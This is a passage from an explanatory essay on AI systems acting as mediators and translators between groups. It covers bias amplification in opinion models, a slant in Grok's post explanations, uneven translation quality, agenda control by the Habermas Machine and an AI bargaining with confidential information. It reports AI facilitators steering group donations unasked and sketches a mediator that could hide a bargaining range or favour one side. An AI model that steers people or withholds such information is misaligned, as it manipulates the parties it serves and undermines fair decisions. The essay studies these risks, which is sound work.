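To see how much power a small push on each message could add up to, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

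Suppose the ten villages are debating how much of a shared reservoir to release in dry years, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). In each round, every village averages the view it started with and the views it hears from the other nine. The weight it gives to its starting view is its stubbornness, λ. The mediator turns each opinion x into

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

where m is the share of the original opinion that survives. The neutral point, ν, is the one opinion that the mediator passes on unchanged, and it pulls all others towards it. If m were 1, the mediator would be faithful.

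Call a village's starting view $x_0$ and the average of what the other villages really think $\bar{x}$. Its next view is then

$$\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)\,m\,\bar{x} + (1-\lambda)(1-m)\,\nu$$

The last term is the same one that an extra neighbour in the village would add if they always held opinion ν, whatever the others said. The researchers call the AI an "invisible neighbor". Every village has the same one, and the villagers don't know that it is part of the debate.

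The effect on the group is easy to work out if all the villages are equally stubborn and listen to each of the others equally. Let $a_0$ be the average opinion at the start and $a$ the average once opinions have stopped moving. Averaging the expression above over all ten villages gives

$$a = \lambda a_0 + (1-\lambda)\big[m\,a + (1-m)\,\nu\big]$$

With a faithful mediator, the solution is $a = a_0$: individual villages change their minds, but the average stays where it was. Otherwise, subtracting $a_0$ from both sides and collecting the terms in $a - a_0$ gives

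$$a - a_0 = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)(\nu - a_0)$$

The fraction before the multiplication sign is the amplification factor. The part after it is the one-off shift, which is how far the mediator would move the average by altering each village's starting view once.

Suppose stubbornness is 0.2, the mediator preserves 0.8 of each opinion, the neutral point is 0.7 and the average starting view is 0.5. The one-off shift is (1 − 0.8) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.2, so the average rises by about 0.089, to 0.589.

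The shift grows because the mediator keeps pushing up opinions it has already raised. After one round, the average has risen by 0.032, which is the one-off shift reduced by the villages' stubbornness. In the second round, the villages send out these higher opinions and the mediator raises them again. Each round adds 64% as much as the previous one, so the total rise approaches 0.032/(1 − 0.64), or 0.089.

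A subtler mediator moves the villages less in total, but repetition multiplies its bias more. If 95% of each opinion survived, the one-off shift would be 0.01, which might well go unnoticed, but repetition would bring the final shift to 0.033.

People are best protected when they hold on to their starting views. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which can't happen if people give their starting view at least half the weight. With λ at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the villages would end up 0.033 from where they began, less than the one-off shift. A village presumably holds its view of how much water it needs to survive that firmly, so a warm translation will hardly change it. Its opinion of whether the neighbours are reasonable, or of what a fair share would be, could move much more.

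Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the spread of opinions through real networks. The main simulations used a map of who followed whom among 81,306 Twitter users, with a fixed share of those users passing every post through Gemma. When 60% of users did so, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's bias. The final shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off shift. The bias had the most effect when opinion was nearly balanced and it favoured the side with slightly fewer supporters.

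The 8.9 is a ratio, so the final shift may be modest if the initial one was tiny. The ratio also comes from a computer model. The network was real and the edits came from real posts, but the researchers assigned the users their opinions and stubbornness, and nobody has yet measured such a drift on a live platform. In one respect, however, the formula fits the river better than Twitter, because it assumes that every opinion passes through the AI. That is true of the ten villages and of few other groups.

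### One guideline in Grok's instructions

Training may have produced all these leanings without any operator asking for them. An operator can also introduce one, possibly by accident.

X, formerly Twitter, has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the AI model Grok gives background on a post. This is added context, like the note about the lower village's old threat. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from instructions X had published and ran it on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. Grok wrote three statements about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each statement took.

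When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements backed it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of Grok's statements backed it and only 4% opposed it. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions included four guidelines for a good response, and the researchers removed each in turn. One was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Without that guideline, the slant was no longer statistically significant. It was also the only guideline that made Grok significantly more likely both to support pro-life posts and to contradict pro-choice ones.

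The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have thought about the subject. The result is still steering, but the audit provides no evidence of manipulation. On the river, an instruction to question established claims would disadvantage the villages with the oldest water rights without naming them.

The models that edited posts had mostly leaned towards abortion rights, but Grok leaned the other way. An operator's wording may be able to outweigh the leaning a model gets from training. This comparison is only suggestive, because Grok was not one of the nine editing models. The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and accessed Grok through its developer interface instead of the button on X.

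### Accurate translations that still lean

Translators have less freedom than editors because a translation has to match an original, while someone who asks for a livelier post has invited changes. *ETHICA-MT* is a set of test cases in six languages where different ideas of ethical translation conflict. Current models mostly represented the source faithfully in these cases, which gives some reason for optimism.

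Earlier evidence was also fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) tested whether three openly available translation systems made text in five languages sound more positive or negative than the original. They found some shifts, but none consistent enough to count as a bias.

More recent work is less comforting. The usual automatic scores for translation reward closeness to a reference translation in wording or general meaning, so they would give similar scores to "we ask you to open the sluice" and "we insist that you open the sluice". *Biases in Translation* (Shafiabadi and Yvon, 2026) compared the position that a text takes before and after translation, using statistical tests that separate a systematic shift from scattered errors. None of the twelve multilingual models tested reliably preserved the position in every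 language direction. This is a demanding standard, because a model fails if it slips in a single direction, so the result is weak evidence of how large or common the shifts are. Still, it means a high accuracy score cannot guarantee the villages a neutral translation.

*Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that differences between two cultures can cause a text's sentiment to change in translation.

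A translator can also favour some speakers by translating them better, without altering anyone's position. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages, in all 420 directions. For each direction, they ranked eight political groups by translation quality, with 0 points for the worst and 7 for the best. If a model translated all the groups equally well, each would average 3.5. The two largest groups, on the centre-right and centre-left, averaged above 4.4 with every model, while the left-wing group GUE/NGL never averaged above 1.5. Members who belonged to no group also scored low.

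Lerner and Yvon acknowledge that rankings can make small gaps look large. When the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, translated into English, the groups' average scores on a 100-point measure ranged only from 39.8 to 41.6. Scores varied much more between languages, from 33.2 for text in Lithuanian to 48.7 for text in Spanish or Romanian. The topics each group talked about may explain part of the political gap, and the researchers want human judges to confirm the gap before anyone acts on it. The models are also small by current standards, but all five translated much the same groups better, so replacing one with another would not have helped the outsiders.

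### Whose words arrive intact

Speakers of small languages can face a more basic problem than a slanted translation, because the model may get the meaning entirely wrong. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) reports that a model translated a sentence in Moksha, an endangered Uralic language spoken in Russia, as "The sun is setting" when it meant "His chin trembled." The model turned another sentence, about a father beginning to laugh, into one about a father staying silent. It produced only one acceptable translation from Moksha without help, and 11 with rule-based language tools. The wrong translations are in fluent English, so an English reader has no reason to suspect them.

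Larger models narrow such gaps but don't close them. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compared translation between related languages with translation between unrelated ones. On a measure of how well translations preserve meaning, where most scores lie between 0 and 1, related languages scored 0.105 higher in the smallest models and 0.049 higher in the largest.

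The kind of text also mattered. Legal texts averaged 39.5 on a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while literary texts averaged 12.4. Some of that difference is harmless, since there are more good ways to translate a novel than a contract. But if one village argues from a written treaty and another from a story about its ancestors, the treaty will probably be translated better.

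In medicine, Singh and colleagues and Feinberg and colleagues got different results when they compared machine and human interpreting, partly because of the languages tested. Singh and colleagues tested only English and Spanish, while Google Translate made most of its serious errors in less common languages. Suppose a consultation contains five passages like those in the Google Translate study, and the errors are independent. At the app's error rates, a Spanish or Vietnamese speaker would have a 46% chance of hearing all five without a clinically significant error, compared with 6% for a speaker of Amharic, Arabic, Burmese or Swahili.

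Feinberg and colleagues tested what physicians said but not what patients answered, so the figures cover only half of a conversation. The figures are also weak evidence of how the human interpreters would have behaved in the room. The interpreters worked from recordings, so they could not answer a patient's question or take over the interview, as some of those in the hospital studies did. A fair test of a machine against a person would have to include both sides' speech and leave the interpreter free to misuse the position.

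Even in widely spoken languages, an AI can serve one side's culture better than the other's. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua use their own languages to discuss issues such as abortion and genetically modified food with a Llama model. Some versions of the model presented the range of views held within a country, and another stuck to one opinion.

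Americans who talked to a version that presented a range of views gained empathy for other cultures, but only indirectly. The conversation improved their mood or left them more satisfied, and those who felt that way scored higher on empathy. The researchers found no such effect among Latin Americans, who were more likely to call the model disrespectful or ignorant of their culture. A Brazilian complained that its answer on genetically modified food read like a school exam essay. The effects among the Americans were small, and the model was talking with people rather than mediating between them, so this is indirect evidence about mediation. Still, being able to translate into people's language evidently does not give a model knowledge of how they think. If a mediator with the same uneven knowledge explained the villages to one another, some villagers would feel understood and others would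 feel caricatured.

### Whether unequal quality transfers power

Bad translation always harms a village, but it only sometimes benefits another. If a flood warning from the headwater village is mistranslated, the lower village suffers and nobody benefits. When the two villages are dividing a fixed amount of water, however, any good argument that the lower village fails to get across leaves more for the headwater village. In such negotiations, unequal translation quality transfers power, even if the company treats every customer in good faith.

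The transfer can happen even when the machine translates both villages equally badly. Misunderstandings delay agreement, and the headwater village keeps the water until the two sides agree. Emerson's question of who needs the relation more therefore matters here too, because the same error rate does more harm to the side that urgently needs an agreement.

Vague messages occasionally help a village because they are less likely to give away how desperate it is. On balance, though, it would be odd to count this vagueness as protection, since it also makes it harder to offer a precise trade or give a believable warning, and the village did not choose it and may not know about it.

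So far the power has gone from one village to another, but the company gains some of it once it can decide who gets better service. It might sell a more accurate version to villages that can afford it, giving them an advantage over the rest. Or it might first improve the languages with the most paying speakers, an ordinary business decision that would keep the smallest villages behind even though nobody meant to harm them.

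Customers usually respond to poor service by leaving. But Feinberg and colleagues note that human interpreters, too, are hardest to find for the languages of small immigrant and refugee groups. The villages with the worst translations would probably also have the fewest alternatives, so the company could ignore their complaints for longest.

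## Deciding what the groups get to choose between

Even a mediator that translated every word faithfully and served every language equally well could decide how the villages' negotiation ends. The villages can only accept, reject or rank the options they are given. If the company's system drafts those options, or chooses the order in which the villages vote on them, it sets the agenda. This works even if nobody believes anything false, so the suspicion that protects the villages when a mediator vouches for bad offers helps them much less here.

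### A single proposal

Suppose five of the villages share a reservoir and currently release 20% of its water in a dry year. Their preferred shares are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Given two options, each village prefers the one closer to its own figure, and a majority can change the share. The company earns a fee on the water released, so it wants 90%.

If any village could propose a share and any other could propose an amendment, they would probably end up at 50%, because three of the five prefer 50% to any higher share and three prefer it to any lower one.

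In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which only one participant, the setter, can make a proposal, and rejecting it leaves things as they are. Here the village that wants 50% has the deciding vote. The present share is 30 points below what it wants, so it will accept anything up to 30 points above. The mediator therefore proposes 80%, or slightly less to avoid a tie, and the villages that want 50%, 70% and 90% vote in favour. They all understand the proposal, and they may know exactly why the company made it.

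If the present share is s and the middle village wants a higher share m, the setter can get anything up to 2m − s:

| Share released now | Highest share a majority will accept | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The worse the present arrangement is for the middle village, the further the mediator can move the result. This is Emerson's point about dependence again, since a village with a tolerable fallback has less need to accept the mediator's proposal. Post-settlement mediation limits the mediator for the same reason. The parties first reach a deal of their own, and they keep it if they reject the mediator's improvement on it.

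The setter also has to know what the middle village wants. If that village really wanted 40%, it would accept no more than 60%, and a proposal of 80% would fail. A mediator that has read every village's messages is unlikely to make this mistake, so the information a broker gains from its position helps it set the agenda.

Giving the villages more chances to vote would not help much if only the mediator can make proposals. A village that rejects 80% and expects to be offered 80% again gains nothing by waiting. Real villagers might still refuse out of anger, so a cautious mediator would ask for less than the model allows.

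### The order of the votes

The five villages disagree along a single scale. When options differ in other ways, the order of the votes can decide the result even if every option gets a vote.

Suppose three villages have money for one project: a reservoir, a canal or a set of wells.

| Village | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Reservoir | Canal | Wells |
| Middle | Canal | Wells | Reservoir |
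| Lower | Wells | Reservoir | Canal |

Two of the three villages prefer the reservoir to the canal, two prefer the canal to the wells, and two prefer the wells to the reservoir. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whichever project the villages choose, a majority would have preferred another.

The mediator suggests a sensible procedure: the groups vote between two of the projects, then between the winner and the third. There are three ways to do this, depending on which two projects go first.

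| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir or canal | Reservoir | Reservoir or wells | Wells |
| Canal or wells | Canal | Canal or reservoir | Reservoir |
| Wells or reservoir | Wells | Wells or canal | Canal |

The project that enters last always wins, so the mediator can pick the winner by picking the order.

The villages could try to outwit the mediator by looking ahead. In the first order, the upper village can see that if the reservoir beats the canal, it will then lose to the wells, the village's last choice. The upper village therefore votes for the canal, which goes on to beat the wells. If all three villages vote this way, the three orders produce the canal, the wells and the reservoir respectively. The order still determines the winner, but each order now produces a different winner than before. To look ahead, each village must also know how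 the others rank the projects, and everything it knows about their rankings came through the mediator.

Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is about 6%, and it rises with more options. If everyone's preferences lie along one scale, as with the reservoir, an odd number of voters never produces a cycle.

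But dividing something up always produces cycles, because any majority can gain by taking from whoever is left out. Suppose the three villages split 100 units of water 34, 33 and 33. The mediator proposes 50, 50 and 0, and the upper and middle villages vote for it. Then it proposes 98, 1 and 1. The upper and lower villages vote for that, the lower because 1 is better than 0, and the upper village now has nearly everything after two majority votes. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when options differ in more than one respect, whoever controls the order of the votes can usually lead voters from almost any starting point to almost any result, provided they vote for the option they prefer at each step.

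### How the Habermas Machine narrows the choice

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes the options itself. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in Britain on small groups, usually of five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members wrote only to the machine and read only what it sent back. Although they shared a language, this put them in much the same position as the villages.

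Somebody first has to choose the question. In the experiments, a language model generated questions from a set of examples, and the researchers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments, without giving the members a say.

Each member then spends five minutes writing an opinion. A language model reads the opinions and drafts possible group statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) says the model could write an almost unlimited number but stops at 16. Any position missing from all 16 drafts is already excluded.

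A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The machine uses these rankings to run a simulated election and keeps only the winning draft. It does all of this four times, leaving four statements.

The members now vote for the first time, by ranking the four statements. The machine returns the winner to them, and each member writes a critique of it, again in private. The machine takes the critiques into account, repeats the drafting and the simulated elections, and offers revised statements for another vote. At the end, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

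| Round | Drafts written | Drafts the members see | Drafts they never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 64 | 4 | 60 |
| Critiques | 64 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 8 | 120 |

The members never see about 94% of the drafts, though the exact share depends on the settings. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives 32 as an example of how many drafts the model might write before a simulated election. With 32 drafts each time, the members would see 8 out of 256.

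Discarding drafts is reasonable in itself, since nobody wants to read 128 versions of a paragraph. But when the researchers tested the machine with parts removed, they found that the hidden, simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts. A draft that beats each of the others head to head wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method uses their sizes to settle it. Nobody has to choose an order of votes, so the trick with the reservoir, the canal and the wells would not work. In that perfectly balanced case, the method would produce a tie. Several nearly identical drafts also do not split the vote, at least if every member ranks them next to each other.

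The machine is more like the setter. Group members can criticise a statement, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot, but they can't add their own to the ballot. A choice of four drafts protects them only if the drafts differ on what they care about. If the four drafts proposed releasing 78%, 79%, 80% and 81% of the reservoir, the villages would have almost no choice, and they couldn't vote to keep the present 20%.

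The machine can also introduce a position of its own. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting from the original paper's supplement. The winning statement proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the participants had suggested. The participants were free to criticise it, but somebody who read only the final statement would take it for the group's own proposal.

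### What the first experiments found

The 2024 experiments made the machine the standard example of AI helping people to agree. Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 participants in all and used Chinchilla, a language model much weaker than today's.

One experiment compared the machine's statements with those written by human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a large bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training for the task but were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

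People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. Human mediators seemed to produce a similar convergence when their statements won, so the procedure may have caused it rather than the AI.

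The minority made up 29% of the members on average. By a measure based on the wording of the texts, its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones, above it. The members' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Separate groups sometimes moved in the same direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. This could mean that people who think carefully about a question tend to reach similar conclusions, or that the mediator all the groups shared leaned one way.

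Tessler and colleagues tested the machine for bias by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of its statements supported that position. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant, and they concluded that bias in the machine did not explain the shifts. The result is evidence against a large effect, but a modest one is still possible. Counting the statements on each side would also miss bias if the machine presented one side's reasons more attractively.

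### Fairer drafts and fairer votes

More recent research has looked at where in this process a group could lose out. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original machine did nothing to make the drafts representative and only prevented exact duplicates. They would like the drafts as a set to reflect the balance of opinion in the group, and individual drafts to contain different compromises.

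They also worry that the model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who usually speak another language or a non-standard form of English. On the river, if the system understood a village's language poorly, it would in effect vote for that village using an inaccurate ranking, without the village knowing. One remedy they suggest is to show people the predictions and let them correct mistakes.

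One proposal for large groups is to work in layers. A thousand residents would divide into 100 tables of ten, and the machine would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of tables, then among the clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level, which would be hard with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But layers add places where a view can disappear. An opinion that one person in ten holds could lose at every table and be left out of every statement that goes up to the next level.

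Chooi and colleagues object to the voting rule, the Schulze method, because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. The finding that minorities influenced the machine's statements was an average, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group.

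One proposal gives each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. Three of the ten villages, or 30%, can block a draft if the alternatives that all three prefer to it make up more than 70% of the drafts the model would write. Four villages can block it if the alternatives they all prefer make up more than 60%. The drafts that no coalition can block form the "proportional veto core".

Chooi and colleagues also found a simple way to pick such a draft with high probability. Their method starts with a large number of drafts, then repeatedly chooses a member at random and deletes that member's least favourite, until one draft is left. The number of drafts needed depends on how close to the guarantee the group wants to get, not on the group's size.

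An experiment tested this with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements on each of six topics, but the voting rules had access to only 20 of each. Each winning statement's score was how much the veto would have to be weakened before nobody could block it, so lower is better. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto method, 0.011 for Schulze and 0.061 for a statement picked at random. The veto method did best, but Schulze's score was also low, so the practical harm may be smaller than the example of the insult suggests.

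A larger problem appeared when a GPT model wrote the winning statement itself. With a mixed population, it scored between 0.003 and 0.010 on abortion. When all the voters were conservatives, it scored between 0.11 and 0.28, depending on the information it had about them. A random statement scored 0.18 and the veto method 0.001. Without information about the voters, the model did worse than a random statement. The conservatives were simulated, with another language model supplying their preferences. Still, a statement that a model writes as common ground may suit the average person but fail a group whose views are far from average, as an isolated village's might be.

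The veto protects people only relative to what the model tends to write, and this limit matters on the river. If 90 out of every 100 drafts favour the headwater village, the three lowest villages could veto the worst 30, but 60 of the remaining 70 would still favour the headwater. Chooi and colleagues recognise that people would have to accept the source of the drafts as fair. A better voting rule therefore reduces the majority's power but still leaves much power with whoever controls the drafting.

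Fairness could instead be built into the writing process. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) argues that voting on finished drafts gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda, because nobody can see which trade-offs it made while writing them. In the paper's method, a separate language model represents each group member and estimates how likely that person would be to choose each possible next word or word fragment. The system uses all these estimates as it builds the statement.

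One version searches for the statement that best suits the group's least satisfied member. In the researchers' tests, its statements scored higher on that measure than the Habermas Machine's.

Another version draws the statement by lottery. It sets the odds by multiplying together how well each member expects to do, and making the product as large as possible. Suppose there are only two possible statements. Seven villages value only the first, and three value only the second. If the first has probability p, the system maximises

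$$p^7(1-p)^3$$

The answer is p = 0.7, so the minority gets its statement three times in ten, whereas a majority vote would never choose it. No coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements it prefers.

In both versions, somebody still has to decide which words are possible at each step, and in practice a base language model may supply only the few most likely words. Both also assume that people are more satisfied with a statement the more likely they are to have written it themselves, but a village could happily sign a treaty in words it would never have used.

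### Whether agreement should be the goal

Some critics think better drafts would not solve the main problem. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design leaves no way for a discussion to end without an agreement, or with the conclusion that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. Participants write opinions and rate statements, but they never have to justify themselves to each other. On this reading, Habermas valued people's willingness to seek agreement through argument and did not expect them always to reach it.

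Palomo Hernández also objects to the choice of questions. The designers' examples included whether reading horoscopes is good for people, but not how to regulate large technology companies such as the one that built the machine. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the machine would work equally well with questions from the participants, so whoever runs it could easily fix this.

Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism in 2024, arguing that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it doesn't give the members a way to refuse. The statements in the experiments had no consequences, so refusal hardly mattered. On the river, a village's power to refuse keeps the setter to 80%. If the villages had to choose one of the mediator's drafts, the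 mediator could offer them only drafts at 90% or above.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) draws a more practical conclusion from these criticisms. High endorsement alone does not show that people deliberated well, because they must also be able to trace and challenge how the machine used their contributions. Zaghouani would ask people to ratify the result, and would also have every draft include at least one criticism from a minority and a line naming the conflicts that remain. That line would help the villages, because a treaty that hides a disagreement about drought will probably fail in the first drought. However, Zaghouani has not yet shown that this design works.

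### Sharing out money with an AI facilitator

A facilitator that only chairs a discussion seems to have less control over the agenda than a machine that drafts every option. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators on groups of three people who shared out real donations. The two studies had 879 participants and a budget of $7,200 for nine charities.

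Each group completed three rounds, each with three different charities. Members first divided the money privately, then talked in an online chat for five minutes, then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations, which gave everyone a reason to agree.

In the first study, 204 people worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, which had only a short instruction to help the group reach agreement. The second study had 675 people and used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member and usually responded to them with a question. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

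| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Change in share for the Global Fund for Women | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

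Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. The participants had the same information and no serious conflict of interest, so the result is weak evidence about groups that have more to disagree about.

The facilitators changed some of the decisions. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the first study, groups with Gemini as facilitator gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. Nobody had asked for either shift, so the facilitators steered the groups without any sign of manipulation.

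Parisi and colleagues treat the steering analysis as exploratory because they designed the studies to measure agreement, not shifts between charities. With nine charities and two facilitators, the second study offered 18 chances to find a shift. A result as strong as the one for the Global Fund for Women would be unlikely to occur by chance in 18 tries. But the shift would look more certain than it was if the statistical test counted three people who had just agreed on a split as three independent answers. The fund still received $838 across both studies, slightly more than an equal ninth of the budget.

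After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered by repetition. When a facilitator restates one member's unusual split, it gives everyone a definite number to start from and makes the proposal seem more legitimate. This explanation is plausible for the summarising facilitator but less convincing for the questioning one, which produced the larger shift. Asking people to justify their choices might favour causes that are easy to defend in a hurry, but the study did not test this.

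Some of the transcripts from the first study show more obvious agenda setting. In one, when the participants had only exchanged greetings, GPT-5 mini offered them three splits to "pick or modify". One participant replied only "option b". The facilitator then averaged the members' figures, asked them to accept the average, and suggested that they propose only small changes to it. When one member raised their figure for a rainforest charity from 20% to 50%, the average rose from 13% to 23%. The facilitator had chosen a rule that rewards whoever makes the most extreme demand.

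In another group, one member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity that houses orphans. A second member had given everything to the animal charities. Gemini repeated both splits and asked if there was any reason to give the orphans a share. The first member then offered to drop the orphans' share, and everyone accepted Gemini's proposal of 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans. The members already leaned this way and might have agreed on it without Gemini. But by asking for a reason to include the orphans, Gemini treated giving them nothing as the default, whereas a group that started from equal shares would have needed a reason to exclude them.

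The participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, for instance by making sure "everyone was heard". Yet members contributed about as unequally as before and wrote slightly fewer messages. People who cared more about where the money went were more likely to want a facilitator. Some of the preference may be due to novelty.

Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the results. The evidence for this is thin, though it would be the most worrying finding for the villages. None of the survey questions were about trust. With a facilitator, participants were about as satisfied with their discussions as without one, and they felt no more heard. The claim seems to rest on their preference for the facilitated rounds and the reasons they gave.

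The preference alone is enough to cause trouble, though. A company that chose its mediator by asking customers which version they liked would have picked one of the facilitators and learned nothing from the customers' answers about the money that moved.

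## Knowing what each side keeps from the other

A mediator that talks to each side in private learns things that neither would tell the other. Suppose the headwater village and the village near the river's mouth have to divide 100 units of water. The headwater village would reject any agreement that leaves it fewer than 35 units, and the lower village would reject any that leaves it fewer than 25. Each tells the mediator its minimum in confidence.

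Only the mediator now knows that an agreement is possible, and that both villages would accept any division giving the headwater village between 35 and 75 units. It can propose 70 units for the headwater village and 30 for the lower one, and tell the lower village that its neighbour will accept nothing less. Or it can propose 40 for the headwater village and 60 for the lower one, and tell the headwater village that the lower one will accept nothing less. Either way, the village that gets the worse deal believes it has accepted the only workable division.

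Unlike voters who face a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the lower village cannot see that something else might have been proposed, because it doesn't know the range exists. Even a mediator that never lies has to pick a point within those 40 units, knowing which village each choice favours. And a company that charges by the message could hide the range and report that the two sides are still too far apart.

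Such knowledge is most useful to whoever makes the offer. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of the same AI model bargain over the price of a single good. In the shortest version, one side made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When GPT-5.1 played a seller making the offer, it took 68.8% of the gains if the two sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and 97.3% if each knew the other's limit. A seller that could only respond got 27.4% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, although it knew the buyer's limit too. A mediator that knows both minimums and writes the proposal is in a stronger position than either village.

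### Why anyone would confide

A buyer who hopes to pay $500 for something may be willing to pay $1,000. Whoever bargains for the buyer needs to know that limit, but a seller who learned it would ask for nearly that much. Yang and Nyarko (2026) observe in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that both sides share the gains from openness, but only the side that opens up risks exploitation. So both keep quiet and may miss terms that both would have preferred.

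A promise of secrecy solves only part of this, because a village can still gain by overstating its need. Suppose the mediator always proposes the midpoint of the range. If both villages are honest, the headwater village keeps 55 units. If it claims to need 45 instead of 35 while the lower village stays honest, it keeps 60. But if it claims 60 and the lower village claims 45, the claims total 105 units, which is more than is available. The mediator then finds no agreement, even though the villages' true needs leave 40 units to spare. Fey and Ramsay's result about shuttle diplomacy depends on the same problem.

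Waiting until after a deal to share private information may help. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch. Before the price is settled, the buyer hides the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have a deal that either can insist on keeping, the buyer can reveal the deadline without the seller using it to raise the price. If the seller was also hiding a wish for a quick sale, they can now reveal that too. In 1985 Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation, proposed bringing in a mediator at this point to look for improvements, and called the result a post-settlement settlement.

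Yang and Nyarko cite an auction study by Onderstal and Yang (2020) as the most direct evidence. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended it when asked before the auction, when doing so could have lowered the price, but 94% of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards.

A secret is safe to reveal after a deal only if the parties won't bargain over the same thing again. The sale of a web address is over once the buyer has paid, but the villages will bargain again next summer, and the lower village's admission that it can live on 25 units will be just as useful then.

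A mediator may also learn things that nobody chose to confide. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, noise and guests. Each talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. One part of the system estimated 11 things about the student, including priorities, emotional state and competitiveness. The system's typical error in inferring students' preferences was 36% lower than the professionals'. The students' trust in their mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups.

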